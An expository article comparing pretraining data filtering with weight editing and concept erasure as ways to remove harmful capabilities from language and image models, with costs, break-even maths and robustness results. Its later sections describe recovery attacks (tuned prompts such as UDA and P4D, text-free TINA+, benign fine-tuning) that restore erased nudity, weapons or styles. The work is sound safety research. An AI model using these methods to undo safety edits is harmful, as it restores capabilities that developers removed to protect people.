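Filtering out whole documents discards useful text when only a few sentences are unwanted, and it misses unwanted sentences in documents that are mostly about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. It uses medicine as a stand-in for a harmful capability and tries to remove it while keeping the closely related subject of biology.

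A model can learn from very short passages. In 2019, Radford saw GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, pick up some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Medical text is similarly scattered across the web. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing those documents would discard as much non-medical text as medical text and leave medical passages in many of the others.

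To filter tokens, a developer needs a label for each one, and labelling them by hand would take far too long. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rewrite a language model's representation of a token as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as references to health, which is rarely true of a single number in the original representation.

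Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, made for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. The researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four standard deviations above the mean. They required two because a general health feature may also respond to ordinary biochemistry. Then they extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed, so the label can cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just the last word.

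Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over an entire pretraining dataset would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used them to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. The classifier combines two small language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards, because the word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on what comes before and after it. It did better than a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues had used.

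For a subject where no autoencoder has suitable features, labels that are easier to produce may be enough. Rathi and Radford also had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of the sentence or document it came from. Classifiers trained on these rough labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens.

Once the classifier has flagged a token, there are two ways to deal with it. The first is loss masking. In ordinary training, every token adds to the loss, but with masking the loss becomes

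$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Take the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", with "insert the catheter" flagged. The model gets no training in predicting those three words. But it still receives them as context when it predicts "before", so training can still change how it represents "catheter".

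The second way, which Rathi and Radford call removal, also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. The model then receives "The nurse will", three placeholders and "before lunch". It can't learn anything from the missing words, but it has to process an incomplete sentence.

The difference matters because a token can affect a model through context alone. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced some words in the training text with wrong ones and masked the loss on exactly those words. Masking repaired none of the damage. Keeping the loss but marking the words as unreliable for later predictions repaired about 40% of it. The experiment tested wrong words rather than medical ones, but it suggests that masking can leave much of a token's influence in place.

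Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two methods reduced medical ability equally, token filtering reduced biology ability less.

### Missed documents and false alarms

Any filter misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on about 30,000 labelled documents and found a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) attribute these figures to the classifier, but the figures describe the keyword list alone.

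Suppose a dataset has one million documents, of which 10,000 are harmful. A filter with 98% recall removes 9,800 of the harmful documents and misses 200. If its precision is 44%, those 9,800 are 44% of everything it removes, so it removes about 22,300 documents, of which about 12,500 are harmless.

However, the precision would probably be much lower in practice. About 36% of the test documents were harmful, a far larger share than anyone would expect on the web. When harmful documents are rarer, a filter finds fewer of them but still flags harmless ones by mistake, so its precision falls. The keyword list flagged 8.42% of documents in real pretraining data. In the invented dataset, that would be 84,200 documents, of which at most 10,000 could be harmful. The table adds this case and a third, also invented, in which the developer removes only documents that look clearly harmful.

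| Filter applied to the invented dataset | Harmful documents left in | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| 98% recall, 44% precision | 200 | about 12,500 |
| 98% recall, flags 8.42% of all documents (precision about 12%) | 200 | 74,400 |
| 70% recall, 80% precision | 3,000 | 1,750 |

Even a filter with 98% recall misses many harmful documents in a large dataset. With the same proportions, 82,000 harmful documents would remain after filtering a dataset of 410 million.

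O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filter's accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They looked at a random sample of what the weak filter had removed from the annealing data. It included virology papers, but also a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Both the keyword list and the classifier had flagged these documents. The researchers chose to accept many false alarms so that the filter would miss less harmful material, and they expect that better engineering can reduce the false alarms.

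Misleading test data can also lead a developer to choose the wrong filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes such a case. The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried six ways of scoring documents. The one that needed the least computation counted the names of dangerous things. A more elaborate one compared a language model trained on harmful text with an ordinary model, and treated a document as suspicious if the first model predicted it much better.

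Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had a language model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content, scored best. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came a close second. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they combined the two in a two-step filter. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons-related questions than one trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone did lower the score. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the invented test documents.

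They then varied the small classifier's threshold. At the setting they chose, the trained model's accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model's harmless abilities did not decline significantly.

Documents that a filter misses do more harm when a model learns from them easily. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and filtered out Spanish stories to try to keep it from learning the language. When they deliberately let even a small share of the Spanish stories through, the model's Spanish improved quickly. This may be an unusually hard case for a filter, because every Spanish story teaches the same common words, whereas a rare laboratory procedure may appear in only a few documents.

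Rathi and Radford found a similar sensitivity to errors when filtering medical text. Their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. When they added more errors at random, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. One remedy is to lower the threshold and remove far more text, in the hope that a large model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This worked better for larger models, but the most aggressive filters also weakened the models' other abilities.

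### Defining the harm in advance

Developers have to decide what a filter should remove before they can measure its errors. O'Brien and colleagues did this by example, using the papers behind an existing test, and they acknowledge that a real developer would face grey areas that they avoided. Rathi and Radford wrote a definition of medicine that included virology, human physiology and neurology, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or pregnancy. This definition suited the medical exams they used for testing, but a developer worried about epidemics would have chosen a different one.

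This kind of definition describes texts, but the developer cares about what the model will be able to do. Some passages about medicine teach a model little, and some that never mention medicine may still help it answer medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that even a sophisticated filter only estimates what a model will learn from the remaining text. Some harmful abilities may also have no separate texts to remove. Anthropic has warned that these abilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor any other method can separate them cleanly.

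The definition also has to be ready early. When Rathi and Radford began masking medical tokens only after 40% of training, filtering was about ten times less effective than when they masked them from the start. So a developer who recognises a danger halfway through training has already lost much of the benefit of filtering.

Developers filter training data for harms they have already identified. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one new model's developers removed sexual content and personal data before training, and postponed detection tailored to individual harms until future models. If someone discovers after training that a seemingly harmless laboratory technique makes a pathogen more dangerous, the papers on that technique will probably have passed the filter. Updating the filter to catch them protects only later models. For the existing model, the developer can retrain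 from scratch on newly filtered data, edit the weights, or rely on safeguards outside the model.

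## What does each route cost?

The usual comparison sets the 150,000 GPU-hours that Gandikota and colleagues cite for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 against the 1,000 small updates of their edit. A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains these models. The edit takes far less computation, but the comparison applies only to a developer who has finished a model, found a problem in it, and must choose between editing it and training again. A developer who hasn't started training will need a training run anyway, so filtering adds only the work of filtering the data. Stability AI, for instance, would probably have used most of the 150,000 hours on its new model even if it had filtered nothing.

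### Filtering before a planned run

O'Brien and colleagues counted $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations for their filter when it used both the keyword list and the classifier throughout. This added 0.83% to the $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations needed to train the model. About 70% of the filter's operations were one-off preparation, mostly using a language model to rewrite papers for training the classifier. Running the finished classifier over the data took about 0.25% as many operations as training the model.

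The keyword list helps keep this figure low. Processing $D$ tokens once with a model of $P$ parameters takes about $2PD$ operations, while training took about $8.32PD$ in these experiments. The classifier has 395 million parameters and the language model 6.86 billion, so running the classifier on every document would have taken about 1.4% of training compute, more than five times the actual figure. The number of tokens cancels out, so for a language model ten times larger, the same classifier would take a tenth of that share. Token filtering can't save compute this way if its classifier has to process all the text, but Rathi and Radford still estimate that running theirs takes a small fraction of pretraining compute.

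Filtering looks more demanding relative to training when measured in time instead of operations. The whole filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 18% of the roughly 15,632 GPU-hours needed to train one model, which took about five days on 128 of the same chips. O'Brien and colleagues do not explain why the two measures differ. The chips may have sat idle for part of the filtering run, for example while ordinary processors did the keyword search, which the operation count leaves out. Even so, filtering the data before training takes much less GPU time than training the model again.

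### Editing a finished model

Editing an image model can take anywhere from seconds to most of a day. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete breakdown of the time in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*. To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they generated 1,100 nude pictures, checked them with a detector, and used an image-editing model to add clothes. They kept the 1,000 best-matched pairs of nude and clothed pictures. Making the pairs took 83 minutes on one graphics card. The edit took another 24 minutes, 17 to work out which weights mattered most for nudity and 7 to fine-tune the model. The total was about 1.8 GPU-hours, and the developer can reuse the pairs if the edit needs repeating.

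Editing weights by formula is faster than fine-tuning them. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) extends UCE with a method that recalculates the cross-attention weights up to 1,000 times and sets most of them to zero. This took less than two minutes, while Concept Ablation, an older fine-tuning method, took 17 minutes on the same hardware.

Upman and colleagues list times for erasing ten concepts on a single Nvidia A40 card. They took the figures for other methods from a 2025 paper on AdaVD, a method that acts while the model generates a picture and does not change the weights. The times include generating ten pictures.

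| Method | Preparing data (seconds) | Fine-tuning (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0 | 72,850 | 20.2 hours |
| Concept Ablation | 9,290 | 1,120 | 2.9 hours |
| MACE | 303 | 232 | 9 minutes |
| AdaVD | 4 | 0 | 22 seconds |

AdaVD is the quickest to set up, but it slows image generation to 1.8 seconds per picture, compared with 0.9 for a model edited with MACE. After about 600 pictures, MACE has taken less time overall, including setup. Upman and colleagues' own method adds another 0.7% to the time for each picture.

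These times come from different graphics cards, so they can't be compared exactly. But the slowest edit in the table takes about 20 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

### More concepts and repeated edits

Fine-tuning usually takes longer as the number of concepts grows. At 1.8 GPU-hours each, ten separate edits by Kim and colleagues' method would take 18 GPU-hours. The time needed to apply a formula, by contrast, hardly changes. The UCE formula uses the concepts only through the products $XX^T$ and $YX^T$, whose size depends on the length of the text vectors and not on the number of concepts. The running time of Novello and Tonello's method depends only on how many times it repeats the calculation.

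The damage to other concepts does grow with the number of concepts erased, as in the earlier test where UCE handled erasing 100 artists but not 500. Upman and colleagues' results show the same problem on a smaller scale. After Concept Ablation removed Snoopy, pictures of Pikachu had an FID of 29.7. The FID rose to 39.6 after Mickey Mouse was also removed, and to 51.2 after SpongeBob was too. SPM showed a similar rise, from 23.9 to 39.8. MACE did not get steadily worse, but its scores were much higher from the start, between 82 and 111.

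Requests to remove concepts may arrive one at a time. For each new request, an editor can fine-tune the already edited model again, which is quick but may add new damage to the old, or go back to the original weights and remove everything on the list again. If each concept takes the 24 minutes that Kim and colleagues needed, and the times add up, ten successive edits take four hours. Starting over at each request means 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 removals, which take 22 hours. A formula avoids this choice, because recalculating the weights for a longer list takes about as long as for a shorter one.

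### Labels, testing and lost data

Computing may be the smaller part of the cost. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, though O'Brien and colleagues could use them without paying for that work. Their computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000. Rathi and Radford avoided most of the expert labour by having existing models label 128,000 documents, but people still had to define the subject and check that the labels made sense.

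Editing a model doesn't always avoid this expense. RMU needs a forget set, so a developer who wants to remove weapons knowledge may need experts to collect much the same data for an edit as for a filter. Edits to image models are often easier to prepare. ESD needs only the concept's name, and Kim and colleagues could build their pairs automatically because good nudity detectors and image editors already existed.

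Filtering also removes some harmless text. To get the same amount of training, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had to repeat some of the remaining text. This did little harm in their experiments. On four tests of general ability, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered model 55.5%, and the weakly filtered model 57.9%. A developer who has less text, or whose filter removes much more of it, would risk a larger drop in performance.

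Testing a new filter is also much slower than testing a new edit, because the developer has to train a model to see the filter's effect. At the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' work, each trial would take another 15,632 GPU-hours. Changing only the filter for the annealing data takes less computation, since the developer can start from the pretrained model and repeat the last eleventh of the training. Small trial models can also help, but they may be too weak for some tests. Rathi and Radford's small models did so badly on medical exams, even without filtering, that they couldn't use the scores to tell whether a filter had worked, so they used exams only for their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters. Gandikota and colleagues raise a related problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0, where each run takes so much computation that it is hard to establish which change in the data caused which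 change in the model.

Removing too much data is easier to fix than removing too little. A developer who has removed too much can train the model further on the missing material, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient, because most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. If the filter left in too much harmful material, the developer has to edit the model or start again.

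Testing can take longer than the edit. One of Kim and colleagues' checks for side effects uses COCO-10K, a set of 10,000 ordinary captioned photographs. They generated their nude pictures at about one every 1.7 seconds, and at that speed, generating one picture for each caption takes about five hours, nearly three times as long as the whole edit. They also ran several kinds of attack on the edited model and asked 50 volunteers to compare its pictures with those from other methods. A filtered model needs tests too, but an editor has to repeat them after every edit.

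A cleaned dataset can be used to train any number of later models, while an edit changes only one set of weights and has to be redone for each new model. Novello and Tonello found that fast edits that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were often less effective on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor whose key and value matrices hold 340 million weights instead of 19 million. After UCE was used to erase Van Gogh's style from the larger model, an automatic classifier still recognised the style in 86% of pictures. Their own method reduced this to 72%, but it also lowered the figure for Picasso, whose style they wanted to keep, from 100% to 58%. A developer may therefore have to find a new method for a new model and then check for new side effects.

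### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer is about to train a language model and suspects that one kind of knowledge will turn out to be a problem. The developer can filter now, or train on everything and then edit or retrain if the problem appears. Let $p$ be the probability that it does. The planned training run is part of every option, so it drops out of the comparison. The expected extra costs are

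- filter now: $L + F$
- edit later: $p\,(L + E)$
- retrain later: $p\,(L + F + T)$

where $L$ is the cost of expert labels, $F$ of preparing and running the filter, $E$ of an edit with its tests, and $T$ of a second training run. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Every option removes the knowledge equally well at the first attempt, with no side effects.
- The developer can define the knowledge before training, and the problem appears only after training.
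- Labels cost 200,000 dollars, the approximate price of WMDP, and all three options need them.
- An H100 costs 2 dollars an hour. This is an invented round price.
- For a small model, training takes 15,632 GPU-hours and filtering 2,880, as in O'Brien and colleagues' work. This uses the higher of the two estimates for the filter.
- An edit with its tests takes 100 GPU-hours on the small model, which is a guess.
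- A larger model has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training it costs 100 times as much, and filtering and editing cost ten times as much.
- Delay and staff time cost nothing, and the developer ignores any harm to other people.
- The developer does not use more elaborate methods, such as distilling an edited model into a new one or masking gradients during training, which have costs of their own.

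The table gives the expected costs when there is a 20% chance that the problem appears.

| | Small model (dollars) | Larger model (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter now | 206,000 | 258,000 |
| Edit later | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Retrain later | 47,000 | 677,000 |

Filtering is cheaper than planning to retrain when

$$p > \frac{L + F}{L + F + T}$$

This threshold is 87% for the small model and 8% for the larger one. Labels cost the same for both models, but training the larger one costs 100 times as much, so a large developer has reason to filter even if the problem is unlikely. If suitable labels already exist, as they did for O'Brien and colleagues, $L$ is zero and the thresholds fall to 16% and 2%. With their lower estimate of 0.83% for the filter, the threshold for the small model is below 1%.

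Editing later is cheaper than filtering now at every value of $p$, even $p = 1$, because $E$ is smaller than $F$ and the developer pays $E$ only if the problem appears. This result could change if the edit were much more expensive or if the developer had to repeat it for many models.

Suppose the problem is certain to appear and the developer trains several small models on the same data. The developer has to buy the labels either way. The filter costs $5,760 once, while each edit costs $200, so filtering becomes cheaper only with the 29th model. But if adjusting and checking each edit also takes $3,000 of staff time, filtering is cheaper from the second model. The result depends much more on the staff time an edit needs than on its computing time.

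A developer who filters the training data can still edit the model later. If the filter missed something, the labels already exist, and editing the small model adds 200 dollars in computing costs.

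## Which holds up better in image models?

### The 2023 comparison

Gandikota and colleagues compared their editing method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), with data filtering. They gave several models the 4,703 prompts in the Inappropriate Image Prompts test set, many of which can lead to nudity without mentioning it, and checked the pictures with NudeNet, a nudity detector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data, produced 417 (48% fewer), and a copy of version 1.4 edited with ESD produced 134 (83% fewer).

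The edited model did best, but the comparison was uneven because version 2.0 also had a different text encoder. In addition, the edit targeted nudity, which is what the detector checks for, while the filter targeted adult content in general.

The detector, NudeNet, is unreliable too. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, found that it often flags covered people, male torsos, armour and even puppets. They built a stricter test that counts a picture only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. On their prompts, NudeNet flagged 94.1% of cases for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 21.2% for an ESD model, while the stricter test flagged 35.6% and 2.5%. On 83 labelled pictures, the stricter test raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. By both tests, ESD removes most nudity under ordinary prompts, but the 2023 counts probably include many harmless pictures.

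Even accurate counts would not show how durable each removal was. Gandikota and colleagues tested the models with a fixed list of prompts. They didn't fine-tune the models first or adjust the prompts to get around the edit, so the test couldn't distinguish a lost capability from one that was still present but blocked.

### Damage to other concepts

The edit seemed at first to do little damage to image quality. Gandikota and colleagues generated images from 30,000 captions of ordinary photographs and measured FID, where lower is better. The original model scored 14.50. With the erasure strength $\eta$ set to 1, the edited model scored 13.68, slightly better, perhaps because the photographs contain no nudity. With $\eta = 3$, it scored 17.27.

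A second experiment found damage to particular subjects, which an average over thousands of everyday scenes can hide. Gandikota and colleagues took ten kinds of object that a classifier recognises easily, such as golf balls and petrol pumps, and made ten edited models, each with one object erased. Every model generated 500 pictures of each object. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine.

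The damage to other objects varied widely. Erasing the French horn reduced accuracy on it from 99.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy on the other objects also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing golf balls reduced accuracy on them from 97.4% to 5.8%, while accuracy on the other objects fell by about 10 percentage points. The edit mostly failed to remove the church, and accuracy on the other objects fell by only 7 points. So a thorough edit doesn't always do heavy damage, but the editor can't tell from a concept's name how much damage to expect.

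Stronger erasure did more damage, as the nudity edits with $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 10$ showed. Even raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 doubled the loss of accuracy on objects to 14%, while the share of nudity cases removed rose to only 88%.

Artists' styles were easier to separate. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist and another picture, and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by similar artists. After an edit to the cross-attention layers, the imitations averaged 1.12. Participants were also more likely to accept imitations of other artists from these edited models than from models using either of two rival techniques, which suggests that the edit damaged those styles less.

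Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off between thoroughness and side effects with STEREO as with gradient ascent. STEREO repeatedly searches for ways to recover the erased concept and trains the model against them. In the strongest recovery test, the concept reappeared in 6.3% of pictures from STEREO models, compared with 71.2% from models edited with UCE. But the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of the STEREO models' pictures, about the same share as with gradient ascent.

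### Edits that act without a prompt

Researchers soon found ways to make edited models produce erased concepts again without changing the weights. Many later methods therefore try to remove a model's ability to draw a concept, rather than its response to the concept's name.

VisualErase, from October 2026, is among the strongest on the published tests. Xiang and colleagues start with pictures that show the unwanted concept and make a matching copy of each without it. For Van Gogh's style, the copy is a realistic version of the same scene. They then train the model to produce the copy when it removes noise from the original picture.

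The training target takes two steps to derive. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ the copy. Adding noise $\epsilon$ to the original gives $z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise. If the model predicts noise $\hat\epsilon$, its implied guess at the clean picture is $(z_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. Setting that guess equal to $z^{\text{ref}}$ gives the prediction that the model should learn to make:

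$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

ESD applies its target only when the prompt names the concept. Xiang and colleagues apply theirs twice, once with a prompt and once with an empty prompt. A further loss keeps the model's behaviour on the harmless copies close to the original model's.

The edited models went through seven recovery tests. For Van Gogh's style, the tests succeeded 40% to 96% of the time on the unedited model. TINA+, the hardest test for the edited models, uses no text, so it checks whether a model can still draw the style from visual information alone. It recovered the style in 60% of cases from an ESD model, 46% from a STEREO model and none from a VisualErase model. The other six tests also failed on the VisualErase model, and for nudity none of the seven succeeded more than 0.1% of the time.

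A control experiment shows that the empty prompt is important. When Xiang and colleagues trained with only the text prompt, TINA+ still recovered the style in 66% of cases, compared with 2% when they trained with only the empty prompt and zero when they used both. Using both prompts raised FID to 22.0, but an additional loss term for harmless pictures lowered it to 14.7, close to the unedited model's 14.0. The training took 14.2 minutes on one H100 processor, not counting the time needed to prepare the pictures.

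Thorough erasure may therefore reduce image quality less than results from the older methods suggested, though FID is an average and could miss damage to individual subjects. The seven tests rely on user inputs, and Xiang and colleagues report no test in which someone fine-tunes the edited model, so their results are better evidence of how complete the erasure is than of how durable it is.

### Four photographs of a dog

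People often fine-tune an open image model on a few photographs so that it can draw their pet or a product they sell. They may have no interest in whatever the developer erased. In November 2026, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, examined whether this ordinary use can undo an edit. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who created WMDP.)

They used seven methods to erase guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then fine-tuned each edited model for 200 steps on the same four photographs of a dog. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured how often the model produced the erased concept. One measure used ordinary prompts for the concept. The other two, UDA and P4D, used prompts tuned to get around an edit.

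After ESD had erased guns, ordinary prompts produced a gun in 2% of cases. Fine-tuning on photographs of the dog raised that to 24%, and raised the UDA success rate from 20% to 51%. The model can hardly have learned to draw guns from photographs of a dog, so much of the ability must have survived the edit.

The figure for P4D fell instead, from 47% to 24%. It also fell, to 28% and 32%, when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other common fine-tuning methods. So fine-tuning did not make the model easier to attack in every respect. One guess is that P4D's prompts exploit peculiarities of the edited weights that fine-tuning changes.

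The table gives the rates, in per cent, before and after the first kind of fine-tuning. Co-Erasing is an edit that learns from both text and example pictures, and SHACE is Li and colleagues' proposed remedy.

| Erased concept | Edit | Ordinary prompts | UDA | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 47 → 24 |
| Guns | UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 8 → 14 |
| Guns | Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 10 → 48 | 15 → 16 |
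| Guns | SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 8 |
| Nudity | ESD | 44 → 50 | 76 → 91 | 87 → 91 |
| Nudity | Co-Erasing | 2 → 30 | 12 → 77 | 12 → 84 |
| Nudity | SHACE | 2 → 6 | 14 → 26 | 10 → 18 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 2 → 8 | 16 → 26 | 26 → 58 |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 2 → 2 | 28 → 26 | 26 → 22 |
| Van Gogh | SHACE | 0 → 4 | 10 → 20 | 8 → 20 |

An edit's score at release was a poor predictor of its score after further training. Co-Erasing at first seemed to block nudity about as well as SHACE and far better than ESD, but after training on the dog photographs, both kinds of tuned prompt drew nudity from it more than three-quarters of the time. By contrast, UCE's erasure of Van Gogh hardly changed. The results do not include rates for the unedited model, so the fraction of the original ability that returned is unknown.

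Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention layers. Each of these layers has several parts, called heads, which process the same input in parallel. Fine-tuning changes some heads much more than others. To measure how much a head has changed, they find the eight main directions in which its outputs vary, before and after fine-tuning, and compute

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\lVert U_0^T U_s \rVert_F^2}{8}$$

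The columns of $U_0$ are the directions before fine-tuning, those of $U_s$ are the directions after $s$ steps, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 if they are at right angles. A head counts as stable if this similarity stays high and the size of its outputs stays about the same. After edited models were fine-tuned, their stable heads produced outputs closer to the original model's than their other heads did. Li and colleagues concluded that an edit which relies on stable heads is likely to be reversed by fine-tuning.

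SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads while it edits the model, so that the edit has to be made in the other weights. After fine-tuning on the dog photographs, ordinary prompts produced a gun 6% of the time, rising to 8% after 600 steps. The list of stable heads came partly from fine-tuning on dogs, which could have given SHACE an advantage, but it did about as well when the photographs showed a person or a vase. It also held up under two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads. Users could still teach the edited model a new subject about as well as they could teach the unedited one.

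The control experiments support freezing some heads more clearly than they support choosing the stable ones. With no heads frozen, the rate for ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 34%. It rose to 6% with the 30 most stable heads frozen, but to only 4% with 30 random heads or the 30 least stable, so freezing almost any set of heads may help an edit last. Stable heads did do better on UDA, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10% and 34%.

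Li and colleagues don't claim that SHACE can stop someone from restoring an erased concept by fine-tuning the model on it. They describe this as an unsolved problem for every method that edits a model's weights. SHACE helps prevent accidental recovery of the concept, which matters most to a developer whose users are honest.

### Why models combine what they learned separately

Filtering has a different problem, because models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of teapots and pictures of moss can draw a teapot made of moss, even if its training data included no such picture. This ability worried Mostaque when he argued against having both children and explicit content in an open model.

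The mathematics of diffusion models helps to explain this. Let $a$ and $b$ be two concepts, and assume that once we know the picture $x$, learning that it shows $a$ tells us nothing more about whether it shows $b$. Then the probability of a picture, given that it shows both, satisfies

$$P(x \mid a, b) \propto P(x)\,P(a \mid x)\,P(b \mid x)$$

Taking the slope of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule, as in the derivation of ESD, gives

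$$\nabla \log P(x \mid a, b) = \nabla \log P(x) + [\nabla \log P(x \mid a) - \nabla \log P(x)] + [\nabla \log P(x \mid b) - \nabla \log P(x)]$$

Each bracket is the correction that one concept makes to the model's prediction. The model can learn the first correction from pictures that show only $a$ and the second from pictures that show only $b$. Adding them gives a direction towards pictures that show both. Gandikota and colleagues took the same idea from earlier work on composing concepts to build ESD, which subtracts a correction instead of adding it.

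A real network processes the whole prompt at once and doesn't calculate this sum explicitly, so it can fail at some combinations, but a developer can't rely on such failures. To prevent a combination by filtering, the developer has to remove at least one of its parts from the training data, and that part usually has many harmless uses.

The filter for *GLIDE* (2021), an image generator from OpenAI, is a drastic example. Before releasing a version of the model, its developers removed pictures of people from the training data to limit many kinds of misuse. They also removed some violent images and hate symbols. The filters left about 67 million captioned pictures out of several hundred million, according to the released version's *Model card*. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that GLIDE's developers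 then couldn't get the model to produce any images of people, harmful or harmless.

So filtering can remove a large subject well enough that ordinary prompts can't produce it. But a generator that can't draw people is much less useful than any commercial one. *GLIDE* also reports that the filtered model kept biases from its data and may have amplified them.

### Removing children from the training data

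Creţu and colleagues tested a narrower filter, which removes images of children but keeps those of adults. They chose to filter out children because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and therefore easier to detect. Child-safety organisations recommend this approach for datasets that contain adult sexual content, and several large AI companies have pledged to follow their recommendations. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI had instead removed sexual content and kept images of children.

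Even so, detection was far from perfect. The best of more than 20 automatic methods, tested on two collections of captioned pictures that people had labelled, combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a keyword search of the captions. On one collection, it found 93.9% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children. Text matching produces some false alarms by finding keywords inside other words, as when a search for "brat" finds "celebration".

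Creţu and colleagues filtered two datasets with this method. The smaller had 2.3 million pictures, and at least 9,800 pictures of children remained after filtering. The larger had 34.3 million pictures of faces, and the method caught only 87.3% of those showing children, so about 519,000 remained. Filtering the larger one took nine days on eight A100 processors. A dataset of billions of pictures would probably still contain millions of pictures of children after filtering.

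They then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. Only the training data differed, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Testing whether the models could produce abuse material would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. Glasses alter a person's appearance, and the model has to combine them with a child, much as it would have to combine the ingredients of a harmful picture. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

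The main measure was the number of tries a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each try succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1 - (1 - r)^n$. With $r$ = 25%, ten tries give a 94.4% chance and eleven give 95.8%, so the user needs eleven.

With the filtered models, the user needed at most 12 tries when the model was trained on the smaller dataset and 9 when it was trained on the larger one. A more determined user needed 9 and 7. The filter lowered the success rate, and the children in the pictures looked about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models, but a dozen tries is a very small obstacle. Creţu and colleagues expect it to be even smaller for commercial models, because more pictures of children remain in larger datasets after filtering and larger models generalise better.

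They propose a stricter standard for an adequate defence:

$$t_1 + t_2 Q \geq t_{\max}$$

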